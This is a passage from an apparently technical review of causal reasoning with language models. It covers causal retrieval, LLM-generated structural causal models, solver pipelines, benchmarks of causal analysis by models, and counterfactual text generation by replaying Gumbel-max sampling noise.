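A much smaller test of a medical system had a similar result. Ngo and Rahgozar (2026), in *Causal-Enhanced AI Agents for Medical Research Screening*, indexed 234 abstracts about exercise for people with dementia. Their agent searches this index with LightRAG and draws a causal diagram from what it finds. Human assessors scored its answers to ten questions at 95 out of 100, compared with 94 for LightRAG without the diagrams and 34 for a model without retrieval.

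Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from retrieval. The agent's answers were also two to three times as long as LightRAG's. Causal diagrams were of little use for most of the questions, such as how many weeks an exercise programme lasted. The diagrams may help a reviewer see how studies relate to each other, but the questions did not test this.

A better experiment would give a model the same facts in different forms, such as plain sentences, undirected links and causal arrows. *Causals* (2026) describes an open graph with 369,184 nodes and about 1.27 million edges, and proposes using it for studies that separate the retrieved knowledge from how it is represented.

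### From a retrieved arrow to an intervention

*Beyond the Parameters* (2026), a survey, states that the causal graphs used in retrieval support "observational, interventional, and counterfactual reasoning modes", but the systems themselves offer less. In CausalRAG2, Wang and colleagues use "causal" to mean "explicit logical dependencies and event sequences described in the text", as opposed to causal discovery from data. By this definition, a text can supply a causal link just by reporting one event after another.

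Wang and colleagues also use "causal" loosely in the CausalRAG paper. They illustrate causal relevance with nappies and beer, which differ in meaning but supposedly sell together. That is an association, and having a baby at home could plausibly cause both purchases. If so, cutting the price of nappies would not increase beer sales.

In other work, "causal" refers to a passage's effect on the answer. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARA*, look for passages whose presence makes a question easier to answer and whose absence makes it harder. If the question is which medicine a patient should avoid, the note "Allergy: amoxicillin" qualifies, though it mentions no cause and effect. A module judges each passage by prompting a language model to imagine its absence, rather than by deleting the passage and comparing the answers. Removing this module lowered the share of questions with a correct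 first result from 84.9% to 80.3% on a benchmark about academic papers, and by one or two points on two others. *From Association to Causation* (2026) draws a causal graph of the search itself, in which a retrieved document is a collider between the keywords it shares with the question and its remaining keywords.

None of these systems calculates a quantity such as P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), and their graphs would not be enough to calculate one. To apply the back-door criterion, an analyst needs a graph that shows every common cause of X and Y. A retrieved graph shows only the links that the documents mention, the program extracted and the search reached, and in some systems a filter then discards links that seem unimportant. An arrow may therefore be missing because the search stopped too early rather than because there is no direct effect.

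Citing a study for every arrow does not close this gap. Ngo and Rahgozar give the example of a path from aerobic exercise to BDNF (a protein that supports nerve cells), then to hippocampal volume, and then to memory. A trial that randomly assigns people to exercise can show that exercise raises BDNF and improves memory. But it does not randomly assign BDNF levels, so a hidden common cause such as general health might explain why people with more BDNF remember better. The diagram does not distinguish arrows supported by a trial from arrows supported only by a correlation.

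*Compressed Causal Reasoning* does report a benefit from retrieval on questions about interventions. Its main subject is quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Llama-3-8B answered 3,000 CLadder questions, 1,000 from each level of Pearl's ladder, and scored 51.2% with 16-bit weights, 50.8% with 8-bit and 51.1% with 4-bit. The study concludes that causal reasoning survives compression, but a model that scores about the same as guessing has little to lose. These are the percentages for the 4-bit model with and without retrieval:

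| | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval | 51.2 | 51.4 | 50.8 |
| With retrieval | 50.7 | 53.1 | 51.4 |

The gain on intervention questions is 17 more correct answers out of 1,000. The study attributes this gain to causal structure, but the retrieval used no arrows from a causal graph. The researchers stored the benchmark's correct answers as "causal facts", and a program retrieved the three most similar to each question. Since CLadder's answers are yes or no, it is unclear what a model could learn from such a fact, other than perhaps the answer itself.

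Retrieved statements can still help an analyst who has data. A guideline to treat the most severe cases first would support the arrow from severity to treatment, which the hospital's records could not supply, and would give the hospital a reason to adjust for severity. That reason would disappear if the doctors had ignored the guideline, and a better search of the same documents might not reveal that they had.

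## A fixed graph run as a program

The hospital may draw an arrow from severity to treatment because of a guideline, but the arrow alone does not give the number of extra recoveries. A conventional program can calculate that number from a fixed graph if it is also given the information the graph lacks. Depending on the system, a language model supplies the mechanisms, the coefficients of an equation, or only a translation of the user's question.

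### Mechanisms made of text

An SCM needs a function for every variable, which is hard to write by hand for something like a doctor's choice of therapy. Bynum and Cho (2024), in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, use a language model instead. They call the result a sequence-driven SCM, because the value of each variable is a sequence of words. It has five parts:

- observed variables, each with a finite list of allowed texts
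- background variables, which have such lists too
- a causal graph over both kinds of variable
- a language model
- an order of the variables in which causes come before their effects

A program generates a record by going through the variables in that order. For each variable, it joins the texts of the parents and leaves out everything else. It then adds each allowed value in turn and looks up the probability M that the language model gives to the whole text. It draws the value v with probability

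P(v | parents) = M(parents' text, v) / Σ_v′ M(parents' text, v′)

If M is 0.003 for one of two allowed values and 0.001 for the other, the program draws the first with probability 3/4. A long phrase usually has a lower probability than a short one, so both the wording and the meaning of an option affect how often the program draws it.

The language model's output cannot depend on a variable missing from its input, so the records follow the graph whatever the model has learned. The fixed order also determines how the parents' texts are arranged, which matters because language models are sensitive to small changes in phrasing.

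Bynum and Cho's smallest example has five variables: a speaker's name, a friend's name, the weather, the speaker's choice between the gym and a run outside, and whether the speaker's marathon time will improve. They use the same variables in two different graphs. The table shows what the language model reads before it supplies each value. It reads nothing before supplying the two names.

| Variable | Weather as a confounder | Weather as a collider |
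|---|---|---|
| Weather | nothing | the choice and the marathon time |
| Gym or run outside | the speaker's name and the weather | the speaker's name |
| Marathon time | the friend's name and the weather | the friend's name |

In one record from the first graph, the speaker is Charlie, the friend is Alice and the weather is cold. The program samples the gym given "Charlie" and "cold", and an improved marathon time given "Alice" and "cold".

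Neither graph has an arrow from the choice to the marathon time, so the true effect is zero in both. Bynum and Cho generated 1,000 records from each graph with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Holding the weather fixed weakened the correlation between the choice and the marathon time in the first graph, where the weather is a confounder, and strengthened it in the second, where it is a collider, as expected. Adjusting for the weather made the estimated effect more accurate only in the first graph. The program follows the user's graph even when it is unrealistic, as in the second graph, where going to the gym changes the weather.

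To intervene with do(weather = hot), the program writes "hot" instead of drawing the weather and generates everything else as before. For a counterfactual about a recorded case, it keeps the background values, copies every variable that is not a descendant of the changed one, and draws only the descendants again. If the weather had been hot, the program would draw Charlie's choice and marathon time again. If Charlie had gone running instead, the marathon time would stay the same, because the first graph has no arrow from the choice to the marathon time. The program recorded the background values when it generated the case, so it does not have to infer them.

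A strict counterfactual also keeps the noise as it was, but these new draws are random. Setting the weather to "cold" could therefore change Charlie's marathon time even though the weather was already cold. Methods that replay the sampler's noise avoid this problem. Bynum and Cho avoid it in their main experiment by using an option's log-probability as the outcome, since the preceding text completely determines that value.

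### Testing estimators on simulated patients

Nobody can observe the same patient with and without a treatment, so real data cannot show how well a method estimates effects on individuals. A sequence-driven SCM provides both outcomes. Bynum and Cho built one with 14 variables about women with breast cancer. The background variables are age, medical condition, medication and menopausal status, and eight more describe the tumour. The cause of interest is the tumour's level of PD-L1, a protein, and the outcome is the choice among four therapy plans. Every variable has arrows to all the later ones, so the language model determines which arrows matter.

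They prepared ten phrasings of each variable and combined them at random into 50 versions of the model. From each version they drew 20 datasets of 1,000 patients, once with GPT-2 and once with Llama-3-8B. They then ran standard estimation methods with default settings on the datasets, and repeated the test with the four background variables hidden. For individual effects, they also used datasets of 10,000 patients to reduce small-sample error.

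The table gives R² on the Llama data. R² is the share of the variation in the true effects that the estimates account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. The average effects come from datasets of 1,000 patients and the individual effects from datasets of 10,000.

| Method | Average effect | Average effect, background hidden | Individual effects | Individual effects, background hidden |
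|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison, no adjustment | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 or less | 0 or less |
| Linear regression | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0 or less | 0 or less |
| Doubly robust forest | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| BART (a sum of many small decision trees) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0 or less |

Causal methods estimated average effects clearly better than the raw comparison did. Individual effects were much harder to estimate, and no method estimated them well when there were hidden confounders. Some methods gave ranges that usually contained the true individual effect, but when the background was hidden, these ranges could be too wide even to rank the patients.

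The simulated patients are not always medically plausible. One takes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, for high blood fats. The estimators can still be tested, because the true effects in the simulated world are known, but such errors would matter to anyone who used the simulation to draw medical conclusions. The effects also varied by language model, as raising PD-L1 had no average effect on the probability of one therapy plan with GPT-2 but always increased it with Llama. Bynum and Cho suggest using such comparisons to audit language models for misinformation or discrimination.

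### One set of training data behind every variable

Bynum and Cho treat the training data as a common cause of every variable that the language model generates, because the same data shaped all the mechanisms. Within records from one unchanging model, the training data are constant, so they cannot make two variables correlate. But pooling records from several models can introduce such a correlation. If Llama produced high PD-L1 more often than GPT-2 and also chose a certain therapy more often, high PD-L1 and that therapy would correlate in the pooled records even if neither model linked them.

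Because the mechanisms share training data, they also share errors. A false claim repeated in many texts can distort several of them at once, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Even when the other variables are hidden, the model's probabilities reflect associations, which may differ from real effects. For example, cold weather may go with winter training in texts, and the model's probabilities for marathon times can reflect that. The program still uses them as P(marathon time | do(weather)). Its calculation is right for the simulated world, but the real effect of the weather may differ. Gui and Toubia's simulated shoppers had the same problem when a higher price changed what the model assumed about the rest of the situation.

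### Asking for coefficients

A language model can also write down a mechanism as an equation. Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-LLM-SCM*, give a model one variable at a time, with its parents, their units and their allowed ranges, and ask for a linear equation. In one example, income depends on age and home ownership, and the model answers:

Income = −10 + 1.5 × Age + 8 × Owner + noise

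Income is in units of $10,000 a year, so a 40-year-old homeowner would earn −10 + 60 + 8 = 58 units, or $580,000. The model's explanation describes the increase of $15,000 for each year of age as plausible.

A program checks each equation by computing the lowest and highest values it can give. For ages 18 to 100, this equation gives values between 17 and 148, within the allowed range of 0 to 500, so it passes. When an equation fails, the program gives the model the reason and the model tries again. In an example about earthquakes, the model had no new evidence but lowered the estimated effect of magnitude, its coefficient in the equation, from 0.12 to 0.07 over four attempts, until the highest possible value fell below the limit.

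Yamaoka and colleagues compared the answers with coefficients from seven published networks. One of their scores rescales the coefficients in each equation to a vector of length 1 and measures its distance from the true vector, rescaled in the same way. For a single equation, 0 means the right proportions and 2 means that every sign is reversed. Graphs with several equations can score higher, because the score combines them. These are averages over 25 runs for six of the networks:

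| Network | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food security (4 variables) | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Muscle wasting (6) | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.35 | 0.98 |
| Vocabulary (8) | 2.04 | 2.56 | 2.27 | 1.76 |
| Algae in lakes (9) | 0.51 | unusable | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Soil liquefaction (10) | 0.84 | 2.01 | 1.27 | 0.88 |
| Credit card spending (12) | 1.00 | 2.05 | 1.55 | 1.96 |

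GPT-5.4 came close on food security, but no model was reliable across the networks. The scoring is also lenient, since a model could make every coefficient ten times too large and still get a perfect score. But GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning switched off, so it might do better in normal use.

The answers were also unstable. The three larger models gave different coefficients from run to run, even at a temperature of zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. GPT-5.4's average error in the raw coefficients fell from 17.0 to 8.1 when the units of the muscle-wasting network changed from micromolar to nanomolar. That change should not affect the slopes, because it multiplies both sides of each equation by a thousand.

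Yamaoka and colleagues added false arrows to the credit card network one at a time. Gemini's score worsened from 1.00 to between 1.24 and 1.99, while GPT-5.4's improved. When the mechanisms are fitted to data, a false arrow does little harm because its fitted coefficient can be close to zero. Here, the prompt presents the false cause as real, and the model must estimate its strength. Yamaoka and colleagues advise against using such estimates for clinical decisions.

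### Translating a question for a solver

Since the hospital has records, its language model does not have to supply any numbers. Suppose the manager asks whether more patients would recover if everybody took the treatment. The model translates this into the graph Z → X, Z → Y, X → Y and the query P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0)). A solver finds that severity meets the back-door criterion, applies the adjustment formula to the records and returns +0.10.

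The solver's arithmetic is reliable, but it can detect only some mistakes in the translation:

| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| The query compares P(Y=1 given X=1) with P(Y=1 given X=0) | −0.14, with no warning |
| The arrow between severity and treatment is reversed | −0.14, with no warning |
| That arrow is missing | −0.14, although a test of the records would contradict the graph |
| The graph includes a hidden confounder that does not exist | No answer, because the effect is not identified |

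*Causal MAS* (Bazgir, Habibdoust and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called Causal-Copilot. Its language model interprets the question, prepares the data and picks an estimation method from a library. The library runs the method, and the language model explains the result. *CausalAgent* (2026) divides the work similarly for causal discovery. The model chooses between the PC algorithm and methods that allow for hidden common causes, and a tool server runs the chosen method. In both systems, the model can also introduce error by choosing the wrong method.

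A program can also check a formula that a language model has derived. Under the hospital's graph, P(y | do(x)) and the adjustment formula are equal, but a grader that compares them character by character would mark them as different. In *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead search for a way to derive one expression from the other. They use probability theory and do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. Their method finds correct answers that simpler grading had marked wrong. It doesn't check the graph itself, so if the graph is wrong, it can accept a wrong formula.

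### Reading the graph and knowing when to stop

The best measurements of the remaining errors come from tests of agents that write their own analysis code. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) generate random SCMs, turn each into a story with a table of data, and ask questions at all three levels of Pearl's ladder. All 12 models they tested recovered the graph from the story almost perfectly, but the stories were unusually clear because a program had checked them against the graph.

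Deciding whether an effect is identified was much harder. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation increases soil erosion, and soil permeability, which is not in the data, affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy is an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment. With a further assumption, it can be used to estimate the effect on fields where the subsidy changes the farmer's decision, but the graph alone does not identify the average effect over all fields. The models' most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect is identified when it is not, and they usually made this error because of an instrument.

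On the harder of two exams, the pass rate for questions with a definite answer, including whether to abstain, ranged from 47.4% for Gemma 4 26B to 90.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.4%. Some models correctly answered nearly every identifiable question but abstained on only about half of the non-identifiable ones.

Leban and colleagues got the correct answers from two existing programs, DoWhy and y0, which determined from each graph whether the effect was identified. A system that passed the model's graph to such a program could avoid many of these errors, at least where the story states the graph as clearly as it does here. The system would still have to estimate the uncertainty well, because the models' 95% intervals missed the true value too often. In three quarters of the misses, the interval had a good centre but was too narrow.

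### Questions from real studies

Published research rarely spells out every arrow. Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, collected 174 questions from 73 papers and three textbooks. GPT-5.3 received each question with the data and a description of the variables. It had to specify the research design, including the variables to adjust for, and then calculate the effect in Python. It named the right general strategy for 81.0% of the questions, but the whole specification was right for only 37.9%. These were the most common errors among the 108 wrong specifications, some of which had several:

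| Error | Cases |
|---|---|
| Left out a variable that needs adjustment | 42 |
| Used the wrong label for the effect at a cutoff | 28 |
| Took an observational study for a randomised trial | 24 |
| Chose the wrong treatment variable | 22 |
| Adjusted for a variable that would bias the result | 10 |

Some of these errors are less serious than others. The 28 wrong labels misname the effect, but the calculation may still be right. The 24 mistaken trials all come from the IHDP data on home visits, which began as a randomised trial, so they are one understandable mistake repeated. However, the correct answer in this benchmark adjusts for 25 background variables, and the model adjusted for none.

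Leaving out a necessary variable is equivalent to leaving out a confounder's arrows. In questions about gender quotas in parliaments and health spending, GPT-5.3 gave an empty list of adjustment variables, which a solver would have accepted, while the reference answer adjusts for five characteristics of each country.

The final estimates were often better than the specifications. Their median error was 13.5%, and 83.3% fell within the reference answer's confidence interval. For questions that needed an instrumental variable, the median error was 50.1%. In one such question, the treatment was the share of sisters among a man's siblings, and the model missed that the sex of the next-younger sibling could serve as an instrument.

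### Code that runs and is wrong

Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVerify*, tested how often a finished analysis gives the wrong number. Seven models wrote programs for 100 artificial datasets, and 426 of the 700 programs ran. Of the programs that ran, 15.5% failed: 40 gave an estimate more than 50% away from the reference value, and 26 gave no usable estimate. With a tolerance of 10%, the failure rate was 27.2%. A keyword search of the models' text for the direction of the effect matched the true direction for 67.8% of the correct analyses and 60.0% of the incorrect ones, so the text was a poor indicator of whether the calculation was correct.

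A second experiment separates the design from the calculation. Nine models read descriptions of 23 published studies and committed to a design for each before seeing any data. They then wrote programs to apply these designs to artificial datasets with the same structure. The programs matched both the reference estimate and its standard error in 15.0% of cases. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' designs with the reference designs and their detailed conventions, the figure rose to 51.5%.

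In cases where the programs ran under both designs, the success rate rose from 35.9% to 98.5%. This suggests that most of the remaining failures were programs that did not run. The models had a length limit on their answers and could use only general packages, with no causal-inference library. A tested solver would probably have prevented many of these failures, but it could not have supplied the missing design.

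The question left part of that design unspecified. In a first review, only 12.3% of the models' designs had no critical mismatch. That share rose to 74.9% after the reviewers dropped one type of convention from the scoring and set aside differences that the descriptions did not settle. A solver needs such details, so a language model given an incomplete question has to guess them or ask for them.

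Claude models built the reference designs under the researchers' direction, and the two Claude models in the test did best with them. Among the other models, the success rate still rose from 9.3% to 39.4%. In a later test on six new studies, the success rate rose from 6.1% to 24.1%, but on the two newest studies the whole gain came from the Claude models. The reference designs may therefore have helped partly by matching conventions that Claude models share.

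Asking a second model is a weak check on the result. In an early trial, models from two companies returned the same wrong estimate, 5.075 instead of 1.428, because both applied a standard routine to a truncated range of data. A better check is for the hospital's doctors to read the graph and the query before the solver runs, because they know when the nurses recorded severity, which is information the solver lacks.

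## Counterfactual text from a causal model of sampling

An SCM can also describe how a language model generates text, with the prompt and the tokens as its variables and the sampler's randomness as its noise. From a given text, one can then compute what the model would have generated if an earlier word, the prompt or the model itself had been different.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference between an intervention and a counterfactual with a model whose output gives its favourite colour as blue, the colour of the sea. An intervention replaces "blue" with "purple" and generates the rest of the text with new random numbers. In the illustration, the new text thanks the user for asking. Because the random numbers changed too, the same thanks might have followed "blue", so the result shows only what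 can follow "purple" in general. A counterfactual shows what would have followed "purple" in the original run, because it replaces the word but reuses the original random numbers. In the illustration, the counterfactual text describes purple as the colour of lavender.

Reusing the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, does not solve this. The sampler had made several draws before it reached "blue". If it restarts at "purple" with the same seed, every later position gets a draw that was originally used for an earlier position.

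### The Gumbel-max mechanism

To keep the draws fixed, the sampler needs a rule that separates them from the model's probabilities. The Gumbel-max rule gives each token v in the vocabulary its own noise value g_v and picks the token with the highest total:

next token = argmax_v [log P(v | text so far) + g_v], where g_v = −log(−log u_v)

Each u_v is a random number between 0 and 1. Noise of this form, called Gumbel noise, ensures that each token is selected with exactly the probability the model assigns it.

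Suppose two tokens, A and B, have noise values of 0.37 and 0.67. The table shows the totals for three pairs of probabilities.

| Probabilities of A and B | Total for A | Total for B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 (original) | −0.51 + 0.37 = −0.14 | −0.92 + 0.67 = −0.25 | A |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.36 + 0.37 = 0.01 | −1.20 + 0.67 = −0.53 | A |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.69 + 0.37 = −0.32 | −0.69 + 0.67 = −0.02 | B |

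Other noise values would have kept A in the last row. The sampler chooses A in 60% of all draws at the original probabilities and 50% at the new ones. With two tokens, every draw that gives A at the new probabilities also gives A at the original ones. So if the sampler originally chose A, the probability that it would still have chosen A is 0.5/0.6, or five in six, compared with one in two if it sampled again with fresh noise.

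### Replaying recorded noise

Chatzi and colleagues build this rule into the sampler. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. While the model writes the original text, save the state of the random generator at every position.
2. Copy the text up to the word in question and change that word.
3. At each later position, compute the new probabilities, regenerate the old noise from the saved state, and pick the token with the highest total.

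Saving the states takes little memory. In PyTorch, a common software library, a state is 16 integers, whereas the noise has one value for every token in the vocabulary.

In one test, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island, loses the gold and ends up alone. Chatzi and colleagues renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the same sampling noise. The next two sentences stayed almost the same, but then Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. With new noise, the story diverged after a few words. When they instead deleted the word "trusty" from the description of the ship and reused the original noise, only the last few words changed. Since the noise was the same, the happy ending must have come from the name's effect on the model's probabilities, although the name should hardly matter to the plot.

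They also changed random words in the answers to 2,000 questions, using Llama and a second model, Ministral 8B. Replayed continuations were closer to the originals than fresh ones were, measured by edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other).

In a third experiment, Chatzi and colleagues tested Llama for bias. Llama generated census records for 114 people with an income, and the researchers changed each person's sex and replayed the rest of the record with the same noise. For most men, the income stayed the same or fell, and for most women it stayed the same or rose. The original records did not show this, because the median incomes of men and women were identical. Repeated sampling could also have found an average effect, but replaying compares each person with a near copy, so less of the difference is due to chance. The result is only an illustration, because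 it covers 114 people from one model. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays noise in the same way to generate counterfactual versions of student writing.

### Inferring the noise from a finished text

Usually nobody has saved the generator's states. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore infer the noise from the text itself, which is the abduction step for an SCM of this kind. At each position, the token in the text must have had the highest total, and this limits what the noise can have been. Their algorithm draws a possible set of values in three steps:

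1. Draw the winning total. If the scores are log-probabilities, it follows a standard Gumbel distribution.
2. Draw a total for every other token from that token's own Gumbel distribution, cut off at the winning total.
3. Subtract each token's log-probability from its total, which leaves the noise.

Suppose the text in the two-token example contains A, and the algorithm draws totals of 0.20 for A and −0.50 for B. Subtracting the log-probabilities, −0.51 for A and −0.92 for B, gives noise of 0.71 for A and 0.42 for B. A would therefore still win if the two tokens were equally probable. Another run of the algorithm could give noise for which B would win, so one text has a distribution of counterfactuals. If the counterfactual text is longer than the original, the algorithm draws fresh noise for the extra positions.

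Ravfogel and colleagues used this to look for side effects of changes to a model. They used MEMIT, which rewrites facts in a model's weights, to make one copy of GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome and another place koalas in New Zealand. They also steered models towards honesty or towards female biographies by shifting their internal representations, and compared LLaMA3 with its instruction-tuned version. Each original model continued the openings of 500 Wikipedia sentences, and the algorithm computed what the changed model would have written with the same noise.

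Few of these sentences were about the Louvre, koalas or the other targets, so a precise change should have left them unchanged. MEMIT changed them least, with an edit distance of 10–15%. In one case, instruction tuning turned an Egyptian weightlifter into a squash player, which Ravfogel and colleagues count as a correction.

MEMIT also had side effects in sentences about its target. Of the counterfactuals for 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% moved it to Rome and the rest still named Paris. In one counterfactual, the museum's founder changed from a Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date changed from 1308 to 1108. Not every such change is a fault, since a museum in Rome might well have a different founder.

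Edit distance also exaggerates small effects. Once a single token differs, every later token is conditioned on different text, so one slight change in probability can rewrite the rest of the sentence. If the change to the model had left all the relevant probabilities the same, replaying the noise would have reproduced the original exactly, so any differences prove that probabilities changed. The size of those differences, however, depends partly on the choice of sampler.

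### Another sampler, another counterfactual

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40, and an edit to the prompt changes them to 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49. An older sampling method lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws one number u, and picks the token whose interval contains u. Let u be 0.55.

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Token at u = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
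| Before the edit | 0 to 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.60 to 1 | second |
| After the edit | 0 to 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.51 | 0.51 to 1 | third |

With the noise held fixed, the sampled token changes from the second to the third, although the edit raised both probabilities equally. This happens for every u between 0.51 and 0.60, or 22.5% of the draws that originally gave the second token. It would never happen if the third token came before the second in the vocabulary.

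The Gumbel-max rule always keeps the second token. The edit adds log(0.49/0.40), about 0.20, to the totals of the second and third tokens and subtracts about 2.30 from the first token's total, so any noise that gave the second token the highest total before the edit still does so afterward.

Both samplers produce all three tokens with the right frequencies before and after the edit, so no number of outputs could show which one was in use. Similarly, no trial could distinguish the two versions of the hospital's SCM that agreed on every recovery rate. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) makes this point about any variable with several possible values and concludes that the mechanism must be assumed.

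A sampler is a program, however, so its owner can read the code to see which mechanism it uses. Chatzi and colleagues know their sampler's mechanism because they implemented it. An ordinary model's sampler may well use cumulative probabilities, and the correct counterfactual would then depend on the arbitrary numbering of the vocabulary. Ravfogel and colleagues assume Gumbel-max instead. They prove that if a sampler adds independent noise from one distribution to every score and picks the highest total, only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities for three or more tokens. The proof does not explain why the sampler should have this form. They justify the form by its long use in models of human choice, which is a reason of convenience.

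### Should the counterfactual stay close?

Oberst and Sontag chose Gumbel-max because it has a property they call counterfactual stability. Suppose the sampler chose token i, and a change turns each probability p into p′. Under a stable sampler, the counterfactual token can be j only if

p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i

Another token can replace the original only if its probability was multiplied by a larger factor than the original's. In the three-token example, the factors are 0.1, 1.225 and 1.225, so stability rules out the move from the second token to the third. Other mechanisms besides Gumbel-max are stable, and Gumbel-max can lose stability when the sampler considers only the most likely tokens, as many samplers do. Chatzi and colleagues found that even with such samplers, replayed texts stayed closer to the originals than fresh ones did. The same was true of cumulative sampling, though the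 effect was smaller than with Gumbel-max.

With only two outcomes, stability means a treatment that helps on average never harms anyone. Making this strong claim about a drug requires medical grounds. For text, there is no such fact, so whether to assume stability depends on the purpose. For example, stability suits someone who wants to change one word of a letter and keep the rest.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, points out that a method that favours similar answers is unhelpful for explanations. The aim there is to find a small change to the prompt that produces a very different answer, and the method makes such changes harder to find.

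Beckers also rejects the premise that sampling again gives the wrong answer. He treats each token as truly random given the text before it, with no hidden noise to hold fixed between prompts. What the model wrote after one prompt then carries no information about what it would have written after another, so running it on the new prompt gives a valid counterfactual. This needs no access to the sampler, so it works with any commercial model. In the two-token example, the probability of A when both tokens are equally likely would be 1/2, not 5/6.

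Chatzi and colleagues disagree with Beckers about whether the noise would have been the same under a different prompt, just as the coin in the bet on heads or tails would have landed the same way whatever the player called. In Chatzi and colleagues' sampler, the noise would have been the same because the generator produces it without regard to the prompt. For Beckers, each prompt has its own noise.

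An awkward consequence of his view is that if a comma were added to the prompt, the model might have written something entirely different, even if the comma left every probability unchanged. He allows users to add a preference for similar texts, but as a separate requirement rather than as part of what a counterfactual means.

### Keeping the meaning instead of the token

Even when stability is wanted, it may preserve the chosen token rather than the action it stood for. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in a text game that meets a bear. It can face the bear (option 1), hide (option 2) or run away (option 3), and it answers "2". The counterfactual question is whether the agent would have been as cautious with a lion, in a scene where option 2 is to face the animal. Replaying the noise makes the token "2" more likely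 because the agent chose that token before, so an agent that hid from the bear becomes more likely to face the lion.

Their remedy adds a variable for what an action means, here whether it is cautious or courageous. The method infers the noise behind the meaning of the original action, uses it to predict the meaning in the new scene, and then weights each available action by how well it fits:

P(action | meaning, scene) = P(meaning | action, scene) × P(action | scene) / P(meaning | scene)

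Suppose the model gives the three options in the lion scene probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and that options 1 and 3 are the cautious ones. If the predicted meaning is certainly "cautious", option 1 gets 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4, option 3 gets 0.6 and option 2 gets 0. If the prediction is uncertain, the method averages over the possible meanings. The method needs only samples from the model, though it needs many of them.

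Pona and colleagues compared this with token-level replay in two tasks. In one, they steered GPT2-XL from male towards female biographies and checked whether the person's profession changed. In the other, they changed the last word of a Reddit comment's opening and checked which emotion the continuation expressed. Trained classifiers identified the profession and the emotion. In a second version of each test, GPT-4o mini generated its own categories. The table shows how often the most likely category differed from the original.

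| Task and model | Categories | Token-level replay | Meaning-level method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | Professions | 40% | 4% |
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | Invented | 38% | 12% |
| Comments, GPT2-XL | Emotions | 32% | 2% |
| Comments, GPT2-XL | Invented | 54% | 27% |
| Comments, Llama 3.2 1B | Emotions | 37% | 5% |
| Comments, Llama 3.2 1B | Invented | 67% | 41% |

In one biography, a journalist became a lawyer under token-level replay but remained a journalist under the new method. The comparison is biased toward the new method because it measures the same feature that the method uses to choose its text. On a separate measure, how closely several counterfactuals of the same text resembled one another, the new method did better in 72–82% of cases.

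Keeping the profession fixed is also not always right. If steering a model towards women's biographies really makes it write about fewer journalists, this method would tend to hide that change, which is the kind of side effect Ravfogel and colleagues were looking for. The user has to decide which features should carry over, and that decision affects the answer as much as the choice of sampler does.

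### A different instruction to an agent

When an agent acts on an external system, a counterfactual must hold more fixed than the sampler's noise. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, consider an agent that runs a mobile phone network. An operator asks, for example, for a ten-second test with eight users and a particular rule for sharing capacity. The agent turns the request into settings, the network returns measurements of speed and delay, and the agent writes a report. The operator then wants to know what the report would have been with a different rule.

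In the causal graph, the instruction affects the settings, the settings affect the measurements, and all three affect the report. The agent samples with the Gumbel-max rule and records its noise. The network's noise, which includes radio conditions and users' traffic, is unknown. A simulator therefore stands in for the network, as a function of the settings and a noise term. The method has four steps:

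1. Infer the network's noise from the original settings and measurements. A neural network does this after training on simulator runs for which the noise is known.
2. Give the agent the new instruction and replay its recorded noise to get new settings.
3. Run the simulator with the new settings and the inferred noise to get new measurements.
4. Have the agent write a new report from these, again with its recorded noise.

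Farzaneh and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B as the agent. Their "real" network was a detailed simulation, so they could rerun it under the new instruction with the same random seed and obtain the true counterfactual. The method used only a simpler simulator. The first two rows of the table give the average error in the measurements for 100 cases. The last row shows how often GPT-4 judged a report closest to the true one.

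| | Counterfactual method | New run on the "real" network | New run on the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in speed | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Error in delay | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Closest report | 92% | 8% | 0% |

For questions about a particular test, the counterfactual method was more accurate than a new run on the "real" network. A new run has different radio conditions and traffic, whereas the method used an imperfect simulator with roughly the original conditions. The errors shrank as the researchers made the simulator more realistic. Some error remained even when its dynamics matched those of the "real" network, because the method still had to infer the noise.

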